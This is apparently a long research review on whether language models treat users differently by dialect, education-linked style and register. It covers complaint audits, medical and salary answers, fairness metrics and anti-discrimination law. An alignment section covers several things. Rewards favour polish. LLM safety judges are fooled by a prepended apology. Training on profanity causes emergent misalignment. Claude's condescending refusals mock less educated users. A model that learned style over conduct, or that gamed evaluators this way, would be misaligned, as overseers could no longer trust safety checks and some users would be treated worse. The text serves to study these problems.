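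Little of this variation came from the social group that a style was meant to suggest. Consistent effects of style accounted for 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money between versions of a complaint. The choice of model to write the rewrite accounted for 47%, and the order of the options and random noise together accounted for 12%. Most of the remaining 39% probably reflects chance differences in phrasing, although it could include effects of style that appeared in only one model's rewrites. Averaging Jev's probabilities over six orders of the options reduced disagreement only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

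Priest also changed the facts in 200 of the complaints, because small effects of style would mean little if the systems ignored what the complaints said. One version added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the bank was at fault. The difference between the two versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

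The ratios show that the systems responded to the substance of a complaint, but their size depends on how drastic the edits were. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high mainly because its largest style gap was only about 0.003 on the remedy scale. It was also the least consistent of the three on individual complaints, so a system can treat groups almost equally and still treat individuals within them inconsistently.

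### Delivery, structure and content

To find out what the systems were responding to, Priest had Jev score every version on 19 qualities, added three automatic measures such as sentence length, and sorted all 22 measures into three families. Delivery is how a complaint sounds, including its vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness. Structure is how well it is organised. Content is what it alleges, including the evidence, the harm and the bank's error. The rewrites were supposed to change delivery and leave content alone, and they roughly did. Style accounted for 73% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint, but at most 2.3% of the variation in any measure of content.

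Priest then estimated how much of GPT-4o-mini's gaps each family could account for:

| | Education gap | Socioeconomic gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Structure | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Content | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Total gap | 0.032 | 0.026 |

Two of Priest's results fit the idea of style as a proxy. Delivery accounts for four to seven times as much as content, and the education gap was 0.053 among versions whose intended education level Jev could recognise, compared with 0.009 among the ambiguous ones.

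The large share for structure complicates this. A clear sequence of events helps any reader see what the bank did, so a system may favour well-organised complaints only because they are easier to understand. Customers with muddled complaints still lose out, but poor comprehension needs a different remedy from prejudice. The analysis is also correlational, and polished vocabulary, good grammar and clear organisation tend to occur together. Jev, one of the systems under study, did most of the scoring.

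The 19 qualities don't include honesty. Confidence and politeness are grouped under delivery. A system might treat either as a sign that the customer is telling the truth, but Priest didn't ask the systems to assess the customers.

### Rewrites that changed a fact

Broad scores for content can miss a wrong date or amount, so Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare rewrites with their originals and look for changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. Claude flagged such changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both models had caught nearly all of the deliberate changes of fact in a preliminary check, but they rarely flagged the same ordinary rewrites. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true error rate is uncertain, and no human auditor checked it.

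Many of the flagged changes concerned amounts, responsibility or certainty. Changes in certainty are hard to classify because they affect both style and content. Rewriting "the bank made an error" as "I think the bank may have made an error" makes the tone more tentative and the allegation weaker. No rule for separating wording from facts will settle every such case.

Altered facts don't seem to explain the main results. When Priest removed every version that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts had changed, the chance that GPT-4o-mini made different decisions on money for two versions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. The gaps between groups also barely changed, though this check covered only 40 complaints.

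The bigger limitation is that the styles are a language model's idea of how a rich pensioner or a young person with a high-school education writes, and real customers may write quite differently. Priest also did not vary dialect or race, so the audit can't show whether a complaint in AAE would get a worse remedy.

### Medical questions in informal language

Informal wording had larger effects on medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered roughly 200 patient messages and Reddit posts and had four models, including GPT-4, advise on each. A "colourful" version, which added exclamations such as "wow" and words such as "really" and "very", shifted the advice on whether the patient could manage at home by an average of 12.9%. Hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe" shifted it by 9.8%.

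But typing errors shifted the same advice by 7.0% and stray blank spaces by 6.4%. About half of the effect of colourful language may therefore come from the models' general sensitivity to any change in the text, rather than from what the language suggests about a person. The other half is harder to explain this way, because colourful language also led models to recommend less care. If "really" and "very" changed the meaning at all, they made the symptoms sound worse, which should have led models to recommend more care.

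Models vary a great deal in how much wording changes their decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), colourful language reduced the accuracy of a Qwen model's advice on managing at home from 84.4% to 65.6%, while a Llama model showed no average change when the tone of the messages changed. Colourful language also reduced clinicians' accuracy in deciding whether a patient needed tests or other resources, from 92.1% to 84.5%.

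An earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 cases and reported that the models were more sensitive to style. It measured sensitivity using mutual information, which is high when the decision on the original message helps to predict the decision on the altered one. This measure suits the students, who gave a mixture of answers, but not the models, which almost never recommended managing at home. If a model always answered "no", rewording would never change its decision, yet its mutual information would be zero, the same as if it had answered at random. Models may be more sensitive than people, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

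Dialect can also affect whether a model gets a fact right. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports that almost all the tested models answered exam-style questions more accurately in a prestigious Arabic dialect than in a less prestigious one. This looks like a failure of comprehension or knowledge, which would harm users even without any judgment of their character.

### Answers that depend on who has been talking

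Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of rewrites. They took about 8,000 conversations between people and chatbots from PRISM, a dataset that records participants' backgrounds, and ended each one with a question about symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, a politically charged fact or a starting salary. They worded each question the same way every time, so any difference in the answer had to come from the earlier conversation.

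Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered differently depending on the user's gender, ethnicity and age. For some groups and subjects, answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the same qualifications, both models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, with the largest average gap just over $400.

"More than half of the questions" refers to questions on which the average probability of "yes" differed significantly, not to the share of answers that changed. The researchers measured that probability after thousands of conversations, so even a slight average difference could reach significance. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The salary gap gives a better sense of scale because it is in ordinary units.

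The study's design also doesn't fully support its title. Kearney and colleagues did not separate the effects of style from those of topic, which differs between groups, or of some users stating their identity outright. The results for Black users can't be treated as results for AAE, because most of the Black participants came from Africa. The differences also didn't always disadvantage non-white users, who were generally more likely than white users to be told to seek medical attention. Even so, the study covers a situation that rewrites do not, in which a model can infer things about a user from a whole conversation before it answers.

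### How small gaps fit with large trait ratings

A gap of half a percentage point in remedies seems hard to reconcile with what models infer about writers. When Kondapally and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score matched tweets, dialect had a very large effect on its ratings of articulation. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models were about 20% more likely to apply a negative adjective to a prospective tenant who spoke one of the dialects studied than to one who said the same thing in SAE.

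Some of the contrast comes from the units. If a negative adjective had a 5% chance of coming next, a 20% relative increase would take it to 6%, a rise of one percentage point. Effect sizes such as Cohen's d are not measured in percentage points either.

A decision also depends on more than the system's impression of the writer. Suppose a system scores each complaint and awards money to the top 8.6%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of only about 0.03 standard deviations in the score changes the award rate by 0.5 percentage points. Now suppose a style lowers the system's impression of the writer by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. If each standard deviation of impression moved the score by 0.04 standard deviations, the gap in award rates would still be no more than half a percentage point. Facts about the bank's conduct would almost always outweigh the impression.

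Gaps can be much larger when a model must rely only on its impression of a tweet, as in the sentencing tests. Gaps in the complaint decisions are also small because the system rarely awards money. If it awarded money to half of the complaints in the same example, the same shift in the score would produce a gap of about 1.3 points.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Imagine 1,000 complaints, each written in two styles, where the decision on money differs between the styles for 38 of them. If the first style gets the better decision in 21 of those cases and the second in 17, the average gap between the styles is only 0.4 percentage points, even though nearly 4% of customers would have got a different decision by writing in the other style.

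These explanations show that the findings are compatible, but nobody has measured trait ratings and decisions on the same texts. The trait studies also used dialects, while Priest used imitations of age and class. A simple extension would be to have the three systems rate each customer's honesty and competence as well as choose a remedy. If the explanation based on impressions is right, the gaps should be widest among complaints that cite little evidence, because there the system relies most on the customer's word. Jev has already scored every version for evidence, so Priest could check that prediction without collecting new data.

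## Consequences for alignment and for the character models present

Developers use ratings both to teach models good conduct and to check whether the teaching worked. If raters can mistake a considerate tone for consideration at both stages, a model could learn only the tone and still pass the check. This is a problem for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, and it would exist even if every user wrote in the same dialect.

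### An argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Rewards give polish more credit than it deserves.
2. Training on those rewards makes a model's answers more polished.
3. The polished model sounds more thoughtful or principled, but it doesn't behave better.
4. Evaluators share the taste for polish, so they don't notice.

The first two steps have decent support. Reward models scored jargon higher than people did, and tuning can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in style. But people and reward models agreed about lists, and one open model never learned to use a phrase that raters had favoured.

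*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) came close to testing the third step. The Google DeepMind researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue well about moral questions would also judge them better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both duties in each dilemma. A small Gemma 4 model wrote arguments about a dilemma in sets of eight, with one ethical theory assigned to each set. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

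| Test after training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a hard dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became firmer and more consistent, while its moral judgment stayed the same or got slightly worse. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and it used "because" and "though" less. Allowing for its longer answers reduces that rise to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Still, the reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

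On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the model agreed with them 78.5% of the time when it gave the same verdict in both orders, and 93.3% of the time when people had a strong preference. It wasn't simply a bad judge of arguments, so rewards from people might have had a similar effect, although the study didn't test that.

This supports the third step, but only for one small model that judged its own outputs. The rewarded style was also blunter than "polish" suggests, so a reward can favour responses that sound principled over ones that sound gentle.

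The same study counts against the fourth step. The fables have right answers, and the sycophancy test only checks whether the model agrees with each party in turn, so neither depends on an evaluator's taste. A larger Gemma model not used in the training also detected that the trained model accepted users' framing more often. Evaluators can catch the difference if they test conduct directly.

Language models acting as judges are easier to mislead when they rate a general impression of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models compare answers with copies that were identical except for an apology at the start. The apology did not make the rest of the answer safer, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy with the apology, which had a win rate 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The margin was 83 points with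 GPT-4o as judge and 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R favoured the copy without the apology by 49 points.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by at most 15 points. Refusals often begin with an apology and are usually safe, so the judges had probably learned to treat an apology as a proxy for safety. They did not favor polished answers in general. Invented citations tended to lower an answer's rating, and making an answer wordier had little effect in the realistic test. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier.

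A warm tone can even come with worse conduct. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training four small models on a dataset of empathetic conversations made three of them easier to talk into unsafe answers. Training on a less agreeable persona kept or improved safety in all four, and the models sounded at least as warm as before.

Style doesn't always affect how a model judges a speaker. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents built on a DeepSeek model played Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is lying. The researchers replayed days from 30 games with one player's messages reworded to be simpler, richer, blunter or more polite. The other players' ratings of that player's reliability changed no more than in replays without rewording. This measure counted changes in either direction,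 so it could have missed a small, consistent drop. The simpler messages were also grammatically standard, and players could consider accusations and votes as well as style.

Artificial tests of a few models therefore give some support to the third and fourth steps. No study seems to have followed one model from a reward that favours polish to evaluators who overrate its conduct, so the argument's conclusion is still an inference.

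### Whether safe behaviour carries over to AAE

Preference data contain hardly any African American English, so models learn safe behaviour almost entirely from examples in Standard American English (SAE). They may apply that behaviour to every user, or it may depend partly on the user writing in SAE.

The most direct test is a 2025 blog post, *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* It put a small set of open-ended questions to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), and collected ten answers to each version. GPT-4o scored how well the answers fitted human values, and the scores were nearly identical for the two dialects.

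The author also tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The medical questions in the training data were in SAE, and on most test questions the model behaved better when the user wrote in AAE. In a third experiment, the author trained a model to treat the two dialects differently, and it largely did.

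These results are preliminary. They come from one family of models and a few questions, some of which went against the trend. GPT-5.1 wrote the AAE versions, which differ from the originals in register as well as dialect. In one pair, "to buy something" became "to grab somethin'".

If the second result holds up, it is only partly reassuring, because a good habit learned in SAE could weaken in AAE just as the bad one did. The first experiment found no sign of this, but its questions may have been too easy for an ordinary model to get wrong in either dialect.

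*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how far a trained persona spreads from one domain to another. For each pair of domains, the relationship between what a model learned in the first and how it behaved in the second was about the same across model families and sizes. Researchers might be able to use the same method to measure how much good conduct spreads between Standard American English and African American English, treating each dialect as a domain.

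### Refusals and worse answers

A model can also fail a user by withholding an answer that it gives to others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question they placed a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

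On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they saw no biography. Only Claude refused noticeably more often, declining almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, sometimes including imitations of broken English, in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones.

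The refusals seem to mix doubt about users' competence with distrust of them. Claude told one user that a question's terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. It also withheld answers about weapons, drugs and nuclear power from less educated users from Iran or Russia, which looks more like distrust.

This is overt bias, because the biographies stated the users' traits. The researchers had a language model write many of the biographies and acknowledge that these exaggerate stereotypes. The models are also old. *HealMed* (2026) tested newer ones on medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. But it didn't vary users' education or fluency, so it can't show whether the gap has closed.

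Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied fluency without stating who the user was. They took writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Another model, given a good translation of each request, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

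The researchers scored five aspects of each prompt's fluency from 1 to 4. Higher scores on most of them predicted better answers, with each extra point adding 0.04 to 0.14 to the answer's score. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21. The models rarely copied users' spelling or grammar mistakes, but poorly organised prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

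Grammar seems to have mattered least in the study by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens. When they compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. One of the strongest predictors of answer quality was how fully a prompt developed its ideas, which depends partly on what the user asked for. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that unclear requests get worse answers than to the idea that models penalise nonstandard grammar.

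*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found a larger effect of AAE. When the researchers had a language model convert exam questions into AAE, average accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology and 4 in logic. When they converted questions back into SAE, 93.7% kept their meaning, so lost meaning may explain part of the drop. Elle found a gap of only about 3 points with problems that AAE speakers had rewritten.

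The models also explained their answers to AAE questions in simpler language, with the explanations scoring 5 to 11 points higher on a 100-point scale of reading ease. Simpler language can be considerate or condescending, and reading-ease scores don't distinguish the two. It would help to know whether the simpler explanations left anything out.

A single grammatical feature can cause a failure. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 questions in six varieties of English. When they asked about a specific product in the form "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6% of the questions wrong. When they dropped the copula, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 69% wrong, typically by searching for other products. Rule-based software generated the dialect versions, but this sentence is natural African American English.

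Rufus misunderstood the question but gave no sign of thinking badly of anyone. A model that misunderstands a request can't apply its values to it properly. Other chatbots cope better with imperfect English. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a small interview study, four participants with limited English said the chatbot understood their short, fragmented messages.

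### Coarse language and bad character

The trait studies found that models associate some ways of writing with rudeness. Fine-tuning offers another way to test how strong such associations are. OpenAI found that training a model to answer incorrectly in one narrow domain causes emergent misalignment, while training it to answer correctly does not. Its researchers explain that the model learns to act like the kind of character who would give the answers it is trained on. If this explanation is right and a model links coarse language to bad character, training it on correct, helpful answers full of swearing might change its behavior in other ways too.

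The pseudonymous blogger megasilverfist ran this experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The model first wrote factual answers about random Wikipedia topics. Another model was instructed to rewrite them with frequent profanity while keeping them accurate and helpful. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile or added speculation, which left about 2,000 answers. The blogger trained one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on the originals, then asked both copies the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment.

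An automated grader rated many of the profane model's answers as badly misaligned. The blogger read the 75 worst-rated answers and found that only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 were selfish but not malicious. One answer with the lowest possible rating only swore at a bored user while asking what was boring them. The copy trained on the original answers produced no malicious answers.

The post's title, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, is stronger than its evidence, because most of what the grader penalised was a change of tone, with some loss of coherence. Conduct seems to have changed too, though less, since some answers were degrading or hostile. The blogger compares these answers to those of an unpleasant person who swears a lot, and contrasts them with the cartoonish villainy of models trained to write insecure code.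 But the blogger classified the answers personally, and relatives checked only ten of them.

The grader's mistakes matter as much as the model's behaviour. The blogger had told it that profanity and casual language don't count as misalignment, but it still marked down harmless answers, especially those with a gruff or sassy style. It mistook rudeness for bad values, the reverse of the error with apologies. Another post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, also found that the usual grading method overstates misalignment, in a small model trained on ordinary, benign data. A simple check would be rewriting every answer in the same plain tone before grading it. Any remaining difference between the two models would be more likely to reflect their values.

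Harmless-looking training signals other than profanity may also have wider effects. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* cites a 2025 finding by Anders Woodruff that training on aesthetic preferences alone can cause emergent misalignment. These experiments do not show what would happen with a dialect or an ordinary casual register. Speakers of AAE and SAE alike can swear or avoid swearing. The blogger planned to repeat the experiment with AAE, but no results seem to have appeared.

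### The formal default

Models have a default register. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. With no context, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like register, closer to the school essay than to the Reddit post or the script, and hedged more than in any other setting.

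The setting changed the models' choices as well as their style. In rankings of countries, 37% of comparisons between two settings showed a significant difference. The researchers also tested paraphrases on one model, for which the figure was 37% for settings and 10% for paraphrases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no context. Both settings produce formal prose, so register probably isn't the main cause of the difference. Still, developers who test a model's values only in its default voice can't assume that the results hold in other settings.

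Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting but says that its underlying values should stay the same. It also tells Claude not to demean users in ways they wouldn't want, and not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect evidence. The same reasoning would apply to guessing someone's education or honesty from their grammar. But a specification only states what a developer wants, and the experiments above suggest that a model's tone and conduct can be hard to separate, or even to tell apart.

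One view is that defaulting to formal English is a neutral courtesy, because the reader is unknown and people all over the world learn standard English at school. Formality also avoids presuming intimacy with a stranger. Imitating a user's dialect can be worse, because it may turn into mockery, as it did when Claude Opus answered less educated users in broken English.

The opposing view is that this courtesy is one group's convention and seems neutral only to its members. People who grew up with SAE can write to a chatbot as they speak and get an answer in the same variety. Many AAE speakers have to switch, or accept that the "normal" voice is someone else's. When reward models also score AAE answers lower even after an AAE question, the polite first guess becomes a standard that the user can't change. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) raises a related worry that a model asked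 to stay cold or abrasive may drift back to its usual warmth.

Courtesy seems a sound reason to use a formal voice in a first reply to a stranger. It doesn't justify keeping that voice after the user has asked for another one, or rating a formal answer as kinder or more honest. It is also a weaker reason when formality makes an answer harder to read. In the study where domestic workers praised the chatbot's tolerance for imperfect English, one participant had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies.

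## What fair treatment requires and what the remedies achieve

How people say something is sometimes part of what they do. A customer who ends a complaint with "I know where your manager lives" has made a threat, and the bank can hold that against the customer whatever it decides about the money. By contrast, dropping a copula harms no one, and "He working" means the same as "He is working." To be fair, a model therefore has to respond to some features of style and disregard others, and people don't always agree on which.

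### When register is a fair reason

A judgment can fairly take style into account when the style affects another person or is relevant to the question. Contempt demeans people and courtesy acknowledges them, so both are relevant to judging how someone behaved. Grammar usually isn't, though it can matter for a particular task. A newspaper written in SAE can expect a copy editor to know SAE grammar, but a warehouse has no such reason to test its packers on it.

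The same feature can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. In the complaint audit, Priest classed politeness and rudeness as irrelevant. That seems right for deciding whether a bank owes a refund, because banks overcharge rude customers too, but rudeness would be relevant to deciding whether to ban someone from a branch. Priest also classed emotional intensity as irrelevant to the remedy, but noted that distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and that some regulators expect firms to recognise such signs.

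A casual register is usually as harmless as a dropped copula, but not always. A doctor who announced a cancer diagnosis in a breezy text message would hurt the patient, and the choice would show some carelessness about the patient's feelings because the doctor could easily have written differently. People who write in the dialect they grew up with have made no comparable choice.

Politeness is harder because its norms differ between groups. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished politeness that keeps a respectful distance, as in "I'm sorry to trouble you", from politeness that signals closeness, as in a nickname or a joke. A reader who expects one kind can mistake the other for disrespect or coldness. Even insults can be friendly, as in a game Labov described among Black teenagers in Harlem in the 1960s, in which players traded outrageous insults about each other's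 families. Everyone understood the insults were untrue, and the game broke down when one came too close to the truth. A model that scored each line for rudeness would rate the whole exchange as hostile.

People can threaten or humiliate each other in any dialect, so not every insult is acceptable. The fairest standard is probably how the person addressed would have understood the words. A model often can't know that from a single message, and then it has no good basis for judging the writer's character.

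### The statistical case for using a cue

Someone could accept that grammar is not part of an act and still want a model to use it as evidence of quality. As the earlier worked example showed, a model that doesn't use formality predicts quality less accurately whenever formality and quality are correlated and quality is hard to detect.

Suppose 12% of complaints in polished prose are justified, compared with 8% of those in unpolished prose. Two customers, one writing in polished prose and the other in unpolished prose, send in the same documents, which are ten times as likely to accompany a justified complaint as an unjustified one. By Bayes' rule, the polished complaint now has a 58% chance of being justified and the unpolished one 47%. A bank that pays whenever the chance is above 50% would pay only the polished writer. Over many cases, it would also make fewer mistakes than a bank that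 ignored style. If the documents were a hundred times as likely to accompany a justified complaint, the chances would be 93% and 90%, and the bank would pay both customers.

The first objection to this defence is factual. The defence depends on the percentages describing the complaints themselves. If staff who liked polished prose decided which past complaints were justified, the 12% and the 8% partly reflect that preference. The defence also has no factual basis when applied to honesty, because there is no evidence that AAE speakers lie more than anyone else.

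Even when the correlation is real, the unpolished writer can object that they sent the same documents as the other customer and lost because of what other people with a similar style had done. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals requires giving proper weight to what they have done with their own lives, though it still allows generalising about them. The philosopher Deborah Hellman objects to compounding injustice. If a customer writes badly because the local school was bad, a bank that pays them less because of their writing makes that earlier wrong worse. The harm also accumulates when landlords and employers use the same cue, because the same people lose each time.

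Supporters can rightly answer that every prediction about a person relies on information about other people, and that a bank which pays unjustified claims passes the cost on to its other customers. But the bank in the example can check its own records instead of guessing from prose. The cue was valuable only because the evidence was weak, and stronger evidence nearly removed the difference between the two customers. The statistical defence is most convincing where nobody can check and mistakes do little harm, as in spam filtering, but it is weak for refunds, jobs and criminal trials, where checking is possible and mistakes are serious.

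### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers use several measures of fairness. Kondapally and colleagues use counterfactual fairness, in a version that Sahaj Garg and colleagues developed in 2019 for programs that classify text. A model f is counterfactually fair if its output stays nearly the same when a text x is replaced by a variant x′ that differs only in a feature that shouldn't matter:

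|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. If ε is 0.5, a model fails when it gives an intelligence score of 2 to an AAE tweet and 3 to its SAE version.

Counterfactual fairness, as Matt Kusner and colleagues originally defined it in 2017, requires a model to make the same prediction about a person as it would have made if that person had belonged to another group. In that case, the person might also have gone to another school, used another bank and had different problems to complain about. Changing only the text is a narrower test, but one that researchers can run.

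The adverse impact ratio compares groups. It is the less favoured group's rate of good outcomes divided by the more favoured group's rate. In US employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, which is known as the four-fifths rule. In Priest's pooled data, the largest gap was between money awards of about 9.3% for low-status styles and 10.1% for high-status ones:

9.3 / 10.1 ≈ 0.92

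Priest gives the more exact figure of 0.917, well above the benchmark of 0.80. The low-status rate would have to fall to about 8.1% for the ratio to reach that benchmark. But Priest chose the benchmark after seeing the results, and a stricter one of 0.90 could not be ruled out. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count as adverse impact.

The ratio also depends on whether a researcher counts awards or refusals. The same two groups have refusal rates of 90.7% and 89.9%, which differ by less than 1% in relative terms. When good outcomes are rare, a tiny gap can fail the test. Rates of 1.0% and 0.7% give a ratio of 0.70, although the difference is only three people in a thousand.

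Priest uses "arbitrariness" to mean the instability of an individual decision under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the complaint, reordering the options or running the system again. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm or similar ones shut a person out of many opportunities at once, but is not usually a problem by itself. Priest cites them for the view that arbitrariness has a moral weight of its own, which may suggest a broader claim than the one they make.

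Three imaginary systems show how the measures can disagree. Each handles 1,000 complaints from polished writers and 1,000 from unpolished writers.

| System | Decisions that change with style (%) | Adverse impact ratio | Decisions that change with the order of the options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone who encloses a bank statement, which 100 polished and 60 unpolished writers do | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
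| Pays 100 complaints in either style, but never the same complaint in both | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ignores style, but lets the order of the options settle doubtful cases | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |

The system that requires a bank statement treats each complaint the same in either style, yet it fails the four-fifths rule badly. Whether that is unfair depends on why unpolished writers enclose fewer statements and whether the bank could find the information itself. The system that pays equal numbers in each style would pass an audit of group rates, even though style alone determines who gets the money. Priest's measure of arbitrariness includes rewording, so it would also catch this system, but reordering the options would not.

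An auditor can't replace these measures with a single score. Counterfactual tests provide the most direct evidence of prejudice against a style, because they change the style and keep the facts the same. But they can't detect harm from a rule that ignores style and demands something that one group seldom has.

### How the law treats neutral cues

A model can mark down African American English without mentioning race. When a neutral practice like this disadvantages a protected group, US lawyers call it disparate impact and EU lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

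US federal agencies were retreating from disparate impact doctrine in 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department decided in July to treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, followed in August, as Appel reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the commission's argument that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. By October, the White House was reviewing a plan by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably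 the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

However, an agency can't repeal the 1991 statute in which Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, and workers can sue under that law themselves. A Black applicant could therefore still have a case if a hiring model rejected them for writing in AAE, though the employer could answer it by showing that the job requires SAE. The Education Department's change matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the civil rights law that covers race discrimination in federally funded schools.

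A European Union directive from 2000 prohibits neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It covers employment, education, and goods and services. It doesn't cover social class, and regional origin may not count as ethnic origin. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart decided that East Germans are not an ethnic group, after an employer returned an applicant's papers with the note "Ossi", a nickname for East Germans. Courts might decide the same about speakers of Bavarian or Saxon.

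### Training a model to give equal scores

The most direct remedy is to train a model to give both versions of a text the same score. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 80% of their 2,019 pairs of tweets for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing. They first recorded the untuned model's score for each SAE tweet on its own, then trained the model to give that score to both the SAE tweet and its AAE version.

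Their summaries of the results conflict. The introduction lists intelligence, sophistication and articulation among the traits on which training reduced bias, and the conclusion describes a significant overall reduction. The detailed results are much less encouraging:

| Traits | Gap when tweets are scored separately | Gap when tweets are scored side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, articulation | Grew | Grew |
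| Determination, sophistication, aggression, rudeness | Grew | Shrank |
| Stupidity, laziness, unsophistication, incoherence, calmness, politeness | Shrank | Grew |

No trait improved in both tests. Training narrowed the gap for six traits when the model scored tweets separately and for four when it scored them side by side. The side-by-side changes were generally smaller. Oddly, the gap in stupidity scores shrank while the gap in intelligence scores grew. The model seems to have learned something about particular questions rather than a general rule that dialect is irrelevant.

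Instructing the model to be fair and unbiased reduced the gaps in the side-by-side test and, for several traits, in the separate one. This sometimes worked better than training, but the effect depended on the instruction's wording.

Equal scores also wouldn't prove that a model had stopped associating AAE with bad traits. Kondapally and colleagues warn that training on scores may produce only superficial agreement. A model that scored every tweet 3 would show no gap between the dialects but would be useless. A better test would include tweets that really are rude or incoherent, to check that the model still recognises them in both dialects. The team used the SAE score as the target because the untuned model was less negative about SAE, but this makes the model's judgment of the SAE version correct by definition.

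### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Another approach leaves the decision model unchanged and removes the style from its input. Priest tested this on 500 complaints in all 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version in plain, neutral, polite English with the events in chronological order, under instructions to keep every fact and make no claim stronger or weaker. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose remedies for the rewritten complaints.

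Positive numbers in the table favour college-educated, high-status or older styles. The scale runs from 0 for no action to 2 for money.

| System and gap | Original styles | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
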